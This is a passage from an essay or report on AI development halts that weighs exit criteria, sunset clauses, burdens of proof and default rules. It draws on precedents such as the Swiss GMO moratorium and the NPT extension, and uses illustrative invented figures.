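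Not knowing when a halt should end is therefore a good reason not to schedule an automatic restart, but it doesn't justify failing to say what evidence would allow work to resume. Even the most pessimistic advocates, Yudkowsky and Soares, have described a way out, which is to leave the problem to researchers with enhanced intelligence. A passage quoted in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* mentions uploading minds to computers as one method.

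Carlsmith expects that enhancing biological brains, and then waiting for the enhanced people to do the research, would take more than a decade. Uploading would avoid the biological delay, but he thinks a trustworthy copy of a human brain is still far off, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem. An advocate of this route could truthfully say that the halt would last at least ten years, and probably much longer, without claiming to know when it would end.

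An end date doesn't have to be a prediction either, since a legislature that passes a ten-year halt may only mean that its successors should decide again. If development restarts unless somebody acts, the legislature has accepted a restart without knowing whether more waiting would be better. If the halt continues unless somebody acts, it has assumed that waiting will be the better default in every future year, which nobody knows. Supporters of an open-ended halt may be right that it is the safer guess, but that is an argument about which mistake would be worse, and someone who guesses differently isn't being dishonest.

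Manheim avoided the difficulty in the 2023 debate by asking for restrictions to continue "forever" on any system that is not "pretty rigorously provably safe". Experts could approve particular kinds of AI as they learned to make them safe. Aviation law similarly prohibits carrying passengers in an uncertified airliner. That rule has no exit criterion, but it is not considered a ban on aircraft because manufacturers keep meeting the standard.

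Barnett replied that a moratorium ordinarily means nobody builds the technology until it ends. He did not object to lasting rules against dangerous AI, provided people knew how to write them. Manheim is more candid about time, since he doesn't promise an end. But if no developer can ever meet the standard, his version has the same effect as a ban.

### Whether a halt keeps options open

A government that puts off damming a valley can still build the dam next year, but it can't get the valley back after flooding it. Economists call the benefit of postponing an irreversible choice until you know more "option value". Supporters of a halt argue that halting has this advantage over launching.

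This advantage depends on what people learn during the wait, as a small example shows. Suppose a launch has a 50 percent chance of disaster. Let success be worth 1, disaster 0, and a future without superintelligence 0.3. Launching now is worth 0.5 on average. After a wait, success is worth only 0.9 because of what people lost in the meantime. If they learn during the wait whether the system is safe, they launch it only if it is, and waiting is worth 0.6. If they learn nothing, the chance of disaster is still 50 percent but success is worth less, so waiting is worth 0.45.

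With these invented numbers, waiting is better than launching if the chance of learning the answer is above one in three. But even if people were certain to learn it, a more than one-in-three chance that nobody could lift the halt afterwards would make launching better. A halt has option value only if people can learn something during it and then act on what they learn, so one that prevents safety research or has no workable way out loses much of this advantage.

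AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists objections others have raised, including the question of whether people are supposed to "build powerful AI never and die when the Earth is eaten by the sun". There is a very long time to reconsider before that happens. Extending a halt by a year doesn't commit anyone to "never", whereas a single bad launch could end everything. The danger is that deadlock and habit make the halt permanent even though each extension looks reversible.

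Some effects of a halt could also outlast it. Deaths during the halt are the plainest example. Carlsmith worries most that enforcement between countries could concentrate power dangerously. He also fears that democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian governments, which could then use AI to gain lasting dominance. Extinction would be more final than either outcome, but a halt that led to a permanent dictatorship would not have kept humanity's options open.

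People can also prepare to stop without stopping yet. MIRI (2024) set out to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI, but in the meantime it asked governments and laboratories to install an "off-switch", meaning the agreements, chip controls and procedures needed to halt dangerous work quickly. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes" and thinks the case for it is quite strong. Manheim argued that it would be foolhardy to refuse to build a stop button just because people might not need more time. A government can do all this without an exit criterion, since nothing has stopped. The risk is that it won't press the button in time, particularly if AI advances faster than inspectors can register chips.

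### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have both argued that even once humanity is safe, it should undertake a "long reflection" to work out what is truly valuable before doing anything that locks in the long-term future. *Long reflection*, a reference article, lists proposed lengths ranging from centuries to MacAskill's "perhaps… a million years".

If superintelligence could permanently set the course of the future, there is a reason to delay even a controllable one, because people might use it to act on values they would later regret. Advocates who support a halt for this reason should say so. A government that promised to end a halt once AI was controllable would mislead the public if it also meant to wait until philosophers agreed about values.

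Ord's plan gives less support to a very long AI halt than the figures suggest. He puts the reflection second, after humanity has reached "existential security", a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. Waiting a few thousand years would sacrifice little then, but it would be extremely dangerous now because the background risk would add up.

A review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Ord as saying that reaching safety is the task of our time and "The rest can wait." The reviewer objects that some philosophical questions can't wait. That objection holds for an AI halt, because we can't decide how much risk to accept without deciding how much future people count relative to people alive now.

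Robin Hanson opposes the long reflection itself in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He argues that many small choices add up to irreversible changes, so preventing them all for centuries would require something like a world government. Halting one technology would require far less control. But reaching existential security may itself require irreversible decisions, such as those about global government, and people would have to make them before the reflection began.

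### Who has to prove what

Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that, since governments don't pause most new technologies, anyone who wants a moratorium should have to show that its benefits clearly outweigh its drawbacks. Carlsmith puts the burden of proof on developers. He thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to argue for its safety in at least as much detail as nuclear operators and aircraft makers do, and that it should be illegal for the company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear standards. His view is more convincing here, because the ordinary presumption in favour of new technology depends on being able to correct mistakes afterwards.

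But putting the burden on developers doesn't settle how much they have to prove. A prosecutor and someone suing a neighbour both have the burden of proof, but the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the person suing usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. An open-ended halt needs a demanding standard as well as a burden on developers, and people who argue for it often defend only the burden.

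The standard of evidence can fall as waiting does more harm. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs. In 1992 the agency adopted an accelerated procedure for serious diseases, under which it accepts early signs of benefit while companies complete longer studies. Companies still had to supply evidence, but they needed less of it before patients could get the drug.

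But a patient who takes an experimental drug mostly risks her own life, whereas a developer of superintelligence would risk everyone's. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody has asked sick and dying people whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure, or asked the families. The growing harm from waiting is therefore a weaker reason to lower the standard for AI than it was for AIDS drugs.

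The principle that people must justify the risks they impose also applies to those who prolong a halt. Ord distinguishes state risks, which last as long as humanity stays in a dangerous condition, from transition risks, which come from passing through a change. Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, said that people need to deal with state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks sustainably. Building superintelligence is a transition risk, so a halt postpones that risk but prolongs the state risks.

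Carlsmith estimates that another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, even if safe superintelligence would end both ordinary deaths and the other threats to humanity. He thinks research could easily keep cutting the risk at that rate for years, though maybe not for decades.

At the start of a halt, developers should have to show that continuing is safe enough. If the risk has hardly fallen in the last ten years of a 40-year halt, the halt's defenders should have to explain what another ten would achieve. Part of the burden of proof shifts to them more because progress has slowed than because the halt has been long. Both sides may be unable to measure the risk well enough to win the argument. Extinction is still less reversible than halting for too long, so in that case it makes sense to keep waiting, though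 with less confidence each time the question comes up.

### Carlsmith's middle position

Carlsmith thinks it would be "a serious mistake" never to build superintelligence, and he doubts that people could enforce such a decision. But he also criticizes those who oppose restraint while admitting that humanity might need it to survive. He writes that their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in the cases where restraint is necessary.

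He would replace the single long pause with a series of decisions. The same checks would apply at every new level of capability, and developers would have a reasonable chance of passing them. This needs less knowledge than a date or a final proof would, because the people in charge only have to judge whether the next step is worth its risk. Development would still stop for a long time if no developer could make a good case for that step.

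Carlsmith also asks supporters of restraint to accept that restraint may stop being the better choice even while a significant risk from misaligned AI remains. This is his largest disagreement with the argument for an open-ended halt. He accepts that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, but he doesn't think people must keep waiting until somebody does.

### When "pause" misleads

A speaker can mislead people without saying anything false. "A pause until AI is proved safe" may describe a law exactly, but listeners will expect the pause to end, and a speaker who is nearly certain that proof is impossible will have misled them. *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI* quotes a critic who says of perfect safety for superintelligence that "you're never gonna get there". He is honest to say so openly, but it would be dishonest of him to campaign for a pause until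 AI is proved safe while keeping that opinion to himself.

Supporters of the same text can also understand it differently. One signatory of the 2025 superintelligence statement wrote in Stuff, a South African technology magazine, that it was "not a call for a temporary pause", unlike the 2023 letter. Yet the statement sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition, so another signatory could reasonably describe it as a pause with no fixed length. *Deconfusing Pauses* proposes using "moratorium" for preventing AGI in the long term and "slowing" for buying time. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, avoids the ambiguity by using "prohibit".

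Advocates can also make a halt sound more permanent than they intend. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* argues that readers of Yudkowsky and Soares would conclude that nobody should ever build superintelligence, which is not what the two believe. Their book discloses their view, but in a footnote. According to Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, the book says that life from Earth should eventually "fill the stars with fun and wonder". MIRI's 2024 strategy puts "Shut it Down" in a heading and the hope of someday building such systems in a footnote.

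MIRI prides itself on being "direct and blunt and honest", and says that many people elsewhere privately agree with it but publish a watered-down message. Yet it discloses only in a footnote that its leaders hope to create superhuman minds. It would be unfair to call this deception, since the footnote is published, but someone who joined the campaign because they object to such minds on principle might be dismayed to learn of it. MIRI could easily move that sentence into the main text.

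### Announcing the expected length

Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not survive being made public. One can apply this test to a halt by asking whether the policy would still work if the government announced how long it really expected the halt to last.

A government that doesn't know when a halt will end should still publish probabilities. Suppose its advisers think there is a 30 percent chance that nobody can ever meet the exit criterion and, if it can be met, a 3 percent chance of success each year. The halt would then have about an even chance of lasting more than 41 years. After 50 years without success, the advisers should raise the chance that the criterion can't be met from 30 to about 66 percent. These inputs are invented, and real advisers would disagree about them, but voters would learn far more from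 a published range than from the word "pause".

Such an announcement might reduce support for the halt, but a halt can lose a vote after full disclosure without failing Kant's test. It fails the test if its designers hide their estimate because the policy depends on nobody knowing it.

Some campaigners may ask for more than they want or expect. One commenter in the 2023 debate told Barnett that most of the good from pushing for a pause would come in ways other than an indefinite pause. Barnett answered that people should be very suspicious of any claim that a policy is bad but campaigning for it is good. Overasking would also work badly as a bargaining tactic if campaigners announced it, because opponents would discount the demand.

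Developers face the same test. If a company's leaders shared Irving's estimate, they would have to tell the public that what they were trying to build had an even chance of killing everyone. The project would be very unlikely to keep public support.

### A coalition that disagrees about the end

Supporters of a halt can reply that political allies rarely have all the same reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorised agreements" for cases where people agree on what to do but not on why. A trade union, a church and a group of computer scientists could all vote for the same halt, even if the scientists expected it to last 15 years and the church hoped it would never end.

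Supporters of a halt can have very different reasons for wanting one. Resilience's *Why artificial intelligence must be stopped now* (2026) objects that people are handing control of finance, warfare, medicine and agriculture to algorithms with "no moral capacity". Proof that developers could control a superintelligence would not answer that objection. Carlsmith acknowledges that "just shut it all down" may suit many members of a coalition better than a detailed plan for approving new systems, but he suspects that a halt without such a plan is less likely to be adopted.

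A coalition of this kind is honest if its members say openly what they each want, but not if its leaders promise patients a restart and promise everyone else that there won't be one. Even an honest coalition has to take a position on how the halt ends once it writes a law, because the law needs a default rule. If the law doesn't say how the halt ends and it continues by default, the members who want it to be permanent get their way without having to argue for it. Members who want a restart should therefore negotiate the exit before the vote, while the others still need their support.

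### Two laws with the same effect

Imagine two neighbouring countries that forbid the same training runs, with the same inspectors and penalties. One calls its law a ban, while the other calls its law a pause until developers prove that superintelligence is safe. Suppose no such proof exists and both laws are still in force after 60 years.

A company could not have trained a frontier model in either country, but other people would have made different plans. In the second country, a student might have spent 40 years looking for the proof, and investors might have kept a laboratory open. If the drafters knew that no proof existed, they wronged these people, even though their law blocked the same training as the ban next door.

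If the drafters instead thought there was a 30 percent chance of finding a proof, the two laws would not be equivalent when they passed, because only the second would allow a restart without a new vote if somebody found one. "Pause" would be a fair name for the second law, provided the drafters also told people that it would probably never end.

Suppose a mathematician produced a valid proof in the law's 20th year, meeting its exit criterion. If the drafters had wanted a pause, they would check the proof and let development restart, perhaps nervously. Rushing to amend the law before the regulator could approve the proof, without any new evidence of danger, would show that they had wanted a ban.

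## Sunset clauses, reviews and other rules for ending a halt

Drafters who want a halt to end can give the law an expiry date, schedule reviews, set the test for ending it in advance or fund the research needed to meet that test. Governments have tried most of these devices in other fields, with mixed results.

### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in their default rule, but that this matters a great deal because legislatures find it so hard to pass anything. With a sunset clause, a halt can't continue just because several bodies fail to agree on ending it. Alexander Hamilton saw another benefit when he defended the two-year limit on American military spending. He expected the limit to make legislators debate the army again and vote "in the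 face of their constituents", and to give opponents a regular chance to raise the alarm.

Few people have seriously studied whether this works, according to the foreword to a report by Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022). Individual cases have had different outcomes. Congress let its ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, but in 2006 it renewed most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it passed after the September 11 attacks.

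The best evidence on routine renewal comes from American states. From 1976, about 36 of them passed laws that would close government agencies on a set date unless legislators reviewed and renewed them. By 1990, 12 states had given up the reviews because of the cost, the lobbying and disappointment that so few agencies closed, according to a survey cited in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022). Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises later research by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, who think the reviews had the most effect in the early rounds, before agencies learned how to survive them. They also report that income per person was about 27 percent higher within ten years of a state adopting such a law. That is far too much to credit to reviews of state agencies, and the figure shrinks when they leave out poorly matched states. More plausibly,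 they also conclude that an expiry date has little effect unless people think the law might expire.

A sunset clause may also help a halt become law. Among 1,025 bills in one Congress, 13 percent of those with a time limit became law, compared with 5 percent of permanent ones, though Congress may put time limits on the kinds of bill it would have passed anyway. Underhill and Ayres asked 1,639 American adults to read about a proposed law with or without a sunset clause. The clause did not raise support overall. It made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones.

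### Waiting for the deadline

A deadline gives opponents of a law a reason to wait for it to expire. Underhill and Ayres describe a sunset clause as a bet that a future stalemate will end in the opponents' favour. During an AI halt, companies could buy chips and design a training run to start on the first legal day. PauseAI rejects a time limit partly because less careful companies could use the pause to catch up with the careful ones, and all of them would be free to race when it ended.

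People can also threaten to block a law's renewal to get something else they want. From 1998, members of the World Trade Organization promised one another not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software, and renewed the promise about every two years. According to WITA's *The WTO Limps Out of MC14*, renewal was easy at first, until some members began to treat the moratorium as a "hostage" in negotiations on other subjects. In March 2026 some members blocked renewal although most supported it, and the moratorium expired, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells expected little immediate effect, because countries need time to set up such duties and many have promised in other agreements not to. The end of an AI pause could have a faster effect, because a developer with a data centre ready could start training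 the next day.

Drafters can delay the effect of a law's expiry. Section 702, the law under which American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies, expired on 12 June 2026. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection continued because a court had approved a one-year certification in March and the law lets agencies keep collecting until the certification runs out. An AI halt could likewise keep its prohibitions in force for a year after a missed renewal, so that a budget dispute would not allow frontier training to restart.

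The delay also makes it easier for legislators to put off the debate. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) reported in November that supporters of Section 702 hoped to revive it by including it in the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority took over and probably reformed it. Renewing it this way would avoid the separate public debate that Hamilton wanted.

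### Switzerland's five-year moratorium

In November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially. Parliament has since extended it five times, by three, four, four, four and five years, and it now runs to the end of 2030.

The moratorium came with a research programme on the disputed question, which should have made an exit possible. The government commissioned the programme in 2005, and the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) justified the first extension as a way to give the research more time. According to TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk say scientists*, the programme ran 30 projects for about 12 million francs, 11 of them on the environmental risks of GM wheat, maize and strawberries. Researchers could grow the plants because the moratorium exempts field trials, as SECB's *Marketing of genetically modified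 organisms* confirms. A drafter who wanted to avoid circular exit criteria for AI would need a similar exemption for experimental training runs, although the resulting models would be much harder to contain than GM plants.

In August 2012 the researchers reported that they had found no identifiable harm. When a newspaper asked party leaders in parliament for their views the next day, even those on the right favoured another extension. TagesWoche's *Scientists’ findings don’t satisfy politicians* quotes a farmers' union official who wanted GM crops to make ecological, agricultural and economic sense, while Greenpeace wanted more evidence on long-term health. The debate has since moved further from safety, and ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026) describes it as being about patents, market concentration and consumers' freedom to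 choose.

These renewals were deliberate. A sunset clause gives opponents of a halt a vote on whether to extend it, and in Switzerland they lost that vote five times. The lower house approved the latest extension by 153 votes to 42, Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reported, and Swissinfo found no votes against it in the upper house. The researchers had also concluded that the available GM crops offered Swiss farmers almost no benefit, so farmers gave up little under the moratorium.

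Still, the research did not end the moratorium, because the law did not tie its end to the findings. The moratorium was set to expire on a fixed date, so parliament could ignore the findings and renew it for other reasons. A research programme for AI could fail in the same way. It could also fail if a government that liked the halt cut its budget, or if researchers worked slowly because their grants would end once they succeeded.

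### Criteria fixed in advance

Drafters can link evidence to an outcome by specifying a test and what happens when someone passes it. Underhill and Ayres distinguish two versions of such a clause, and their distinction also applies to a halt. In the weaker version, passing the test only permits the legislature to act, so the halt continues if the legislature does nothing. In the stronger version, passing the test ends the halt unless the legislature votes to keep it.

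Congress used the stronger version in 2010 to end the rule that barred openly gay people from the American armed forces. The repeal was to take effect 60 days after the president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff certified that the forces were ready for it. All three wanted the rule to end, which helped, and they gave their certification in July 2011. The rule ended that September without another vote.

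A fixed test also solves the problem of moving standards if the law makes it hard to add new conditions. The law might require seven members of a nine-member panel to agree that a newly discovered problem materially raises the risk before it becomes a condition. In the earlier example, researchers who solved five problems a year never finished a list of 20, because each solution revealed a new problem. If the panel added only one in four of these new problems to the list, the researchers would finish in a little over five years.

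The other three-quarters would then remain unsolved when development restarted, and one of them might be fatal. A high bar is therefore safest for conditions unrelated to the original danger, such as patents in the Swiss case or employment in an AI halt. It makes less sense for new ways a model could escape control.

An ordinary statute cannot prevent a later legislature from changing the test for ending a halt. At most, it can require legislators to make the change by public vote rather than letting a regulator make it.

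### Reviews, and the treaty that lost its end date

A scheduled review obliges officials to reconsider a halt and publish their reasons for keeping it. Officials tend to be blamed more for harm from a restart than for harm from waiting, and a review addresses this by making someone sign a statement about both the harm waiting does and the harm a restart might do. It also makes it harder for people to cite safety when their real concern is jobs. But a review doesn't oblige officials to end the halt, and the International Whaling Commission's 1990 review left catch limits at zero.

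The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) shows how reviews are weaker when a treaty has no expiry date. The NPT allows five countries to have nuclear weapons, bars its other members from having them, and requires the five to negotiate towards disarmament. It came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, after which a conference would decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

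*The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes how many countries without nuclear weapons feared that extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely would let the five recognised nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals for ever. A fixed term would have preserved the bargaining power of the countries without nuclear weapons. They gave it up for a package that included stronger reviews every five years, a list of disarmament goals and a resolution on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. A Canadian ambassador called the aim "permanence with accountability". The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, after agreeing that a majority supported doing so.

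The treaty's permanence has lasted better than the accountability. The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed outcome. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* recounts that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 and Russia blocked it in 2022, while in 2026 the United States and Iran could not agree on wording about Iran. The treaty stayed in force each time, so these countries lost little by refusing.

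Supporters of the 1995 decision can reply that the treaty survived three failed conferences because it no longer needed renewal. This is a strong reply, and it also applies to AI. If a halt prevents a catastrophe, its members might prefer a permanent treaty with weak reviews to one that a single failed conference could end.

A review could have more force if officials had to make predictions. They might publish estimates of the risk from restarting and the harm from another year's delay, and forecast what both would be at the next review. If their forecasts of rapid progress had been wrong three times, the next reviewers would have to explain why anyone should believe a fourth. Some of the evidence would be secret, though, so outsiders could not check reasons that relied on it.

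### Comparing the risks, and loosening the standard

A law with a comparative test, which weighs restarting now against waiting another year, must specify how much that year has to reduce the risk. Carlsmith's range was 0.1 to 1 percentage point. Suppose the law requires half a point and the risk starts at 50 percent. If research halves the risk about every seven years, each year removes roughly a tenth of the remaining risk, so waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to 5 percent, after 23 years. If the risk halves only about every 35 years, the halt ends after 35 years at a risk of 25 percent. Bostrom accepts results of this kind, but many people would be appalled by a law that allowed a one-in-four chance of catastrophe because safety research had gone badly.

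The test can also reward failure. If research removed less than 1 percent of the risk a year, the halt in this example would end on the first day. A company that wanted to restart would therefore benefit from either very fast progress or almost none, and very slow progress is easier to arrange. Drafters could forbid a restart while the risk is above a ceiling, such as 10 percent, but the halt might then never end.

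A standard that loosens on a published schedule is harder to exploit. Suppose the criterion is a risk of 1 percent for the first 20 years and then rises by a tenth of a percentage point each year. If research can never reduce the risk below 2 percent, a fixed 1 percent criterion would never be met. Under the rising criterion, the halt ends after about 39 years at a risk of 2.9 percent if research goes at the faster rate, and after 98 years at 8.8 percent if it goes at the slower one. Slow research still leads to a riskier restart, but it also delays the restart by decades, so people who want a restart don't gain by slowing the research.

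The schedule is weak in a different way, because its numbers come from people who know less about AI than their successors will, and because opponents of a restart would campaign to change them before each step.

### One deadlock under two default rules

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a halt is in its tenth year. An independent panel reports a 20 percent chance that restarting would end in catastrophe. One chamber of the legislature votes to restart and the other votes to wait. Such deadlocks last eight years on average.

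If the halt continues by default, it may continue after it could safely have ended. There is an 80 percent chance that the eight years are wasted, so the expected loss is 6.4 years. If the halt lapses by default, there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. The two rules are equally good if a catastrophe is as bad as 32 wasted years. If it is worse, the halt should continue by default.

If only people now alive count, the figure could be about 40 years under Bostrom's assumption that 2.5 percent of people die each year, or 133 years at the real death rate. For anyone who gives much weight to future generations, it would be thousands of years or far more.

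The table adds a third rule, under which a deadlock raises the legal limit on computing by one step instead of keeping or ending the halt. Under the table's assumptions, this step carries a tenth of the risk of a full restart and brings half of the benefit. Losses are measured in wasted years.

| Length of deadlock | A catastrophe is as bad as | Halt continues | Halt lapses | Limit rises one step |
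|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 40 wasted years | 6.4 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 years | 133 wasted years | 6.4 | 26.6 | 5.9 |
| 8 years | 1,000 wasted years | 6.4 | 200 | 23.2 |
| 32 years | 40 wasted years | 25.6 | 8.0 | 13.6 |
| 32 years | 133 wasted years | 25.6 | 26.6 | 15.5 |
| 32 years | 1,000 wasted years | 25.6 | 200 | 32.8 |

A full lapse is the best rule only when the deadlock is very long and future generations don't count. For people who give the future a lot of weight, continuing the halt is best however long the deadlock lasts. This is a serious objection to a plain sunset clause in an AI halt, whatever its merits for state agencies.

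The default rule also affects how likely a deadlock is, because a chamber has no reason to compromise if the default already gives it what it wants, whether that is keeping the halt or ending it. Underhill and Ayres mention legal scholar Yair Listokin's proposal to give an expiring law a deliberately unattractive default, so that legislators have to decide. The one-step rule is a mild version of this, because it allows more computing than one chamber wants and less than the other wants.

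But if each step doubled the limit and the chambers deadlocked at every annual review, the limit would be about 1,000 times higher after ten years, and the halt would have ended without anyone voting to end it. The law would therefore have to allow only one step, or make each further step depend on what testers had learned from models trained under the previous limit.
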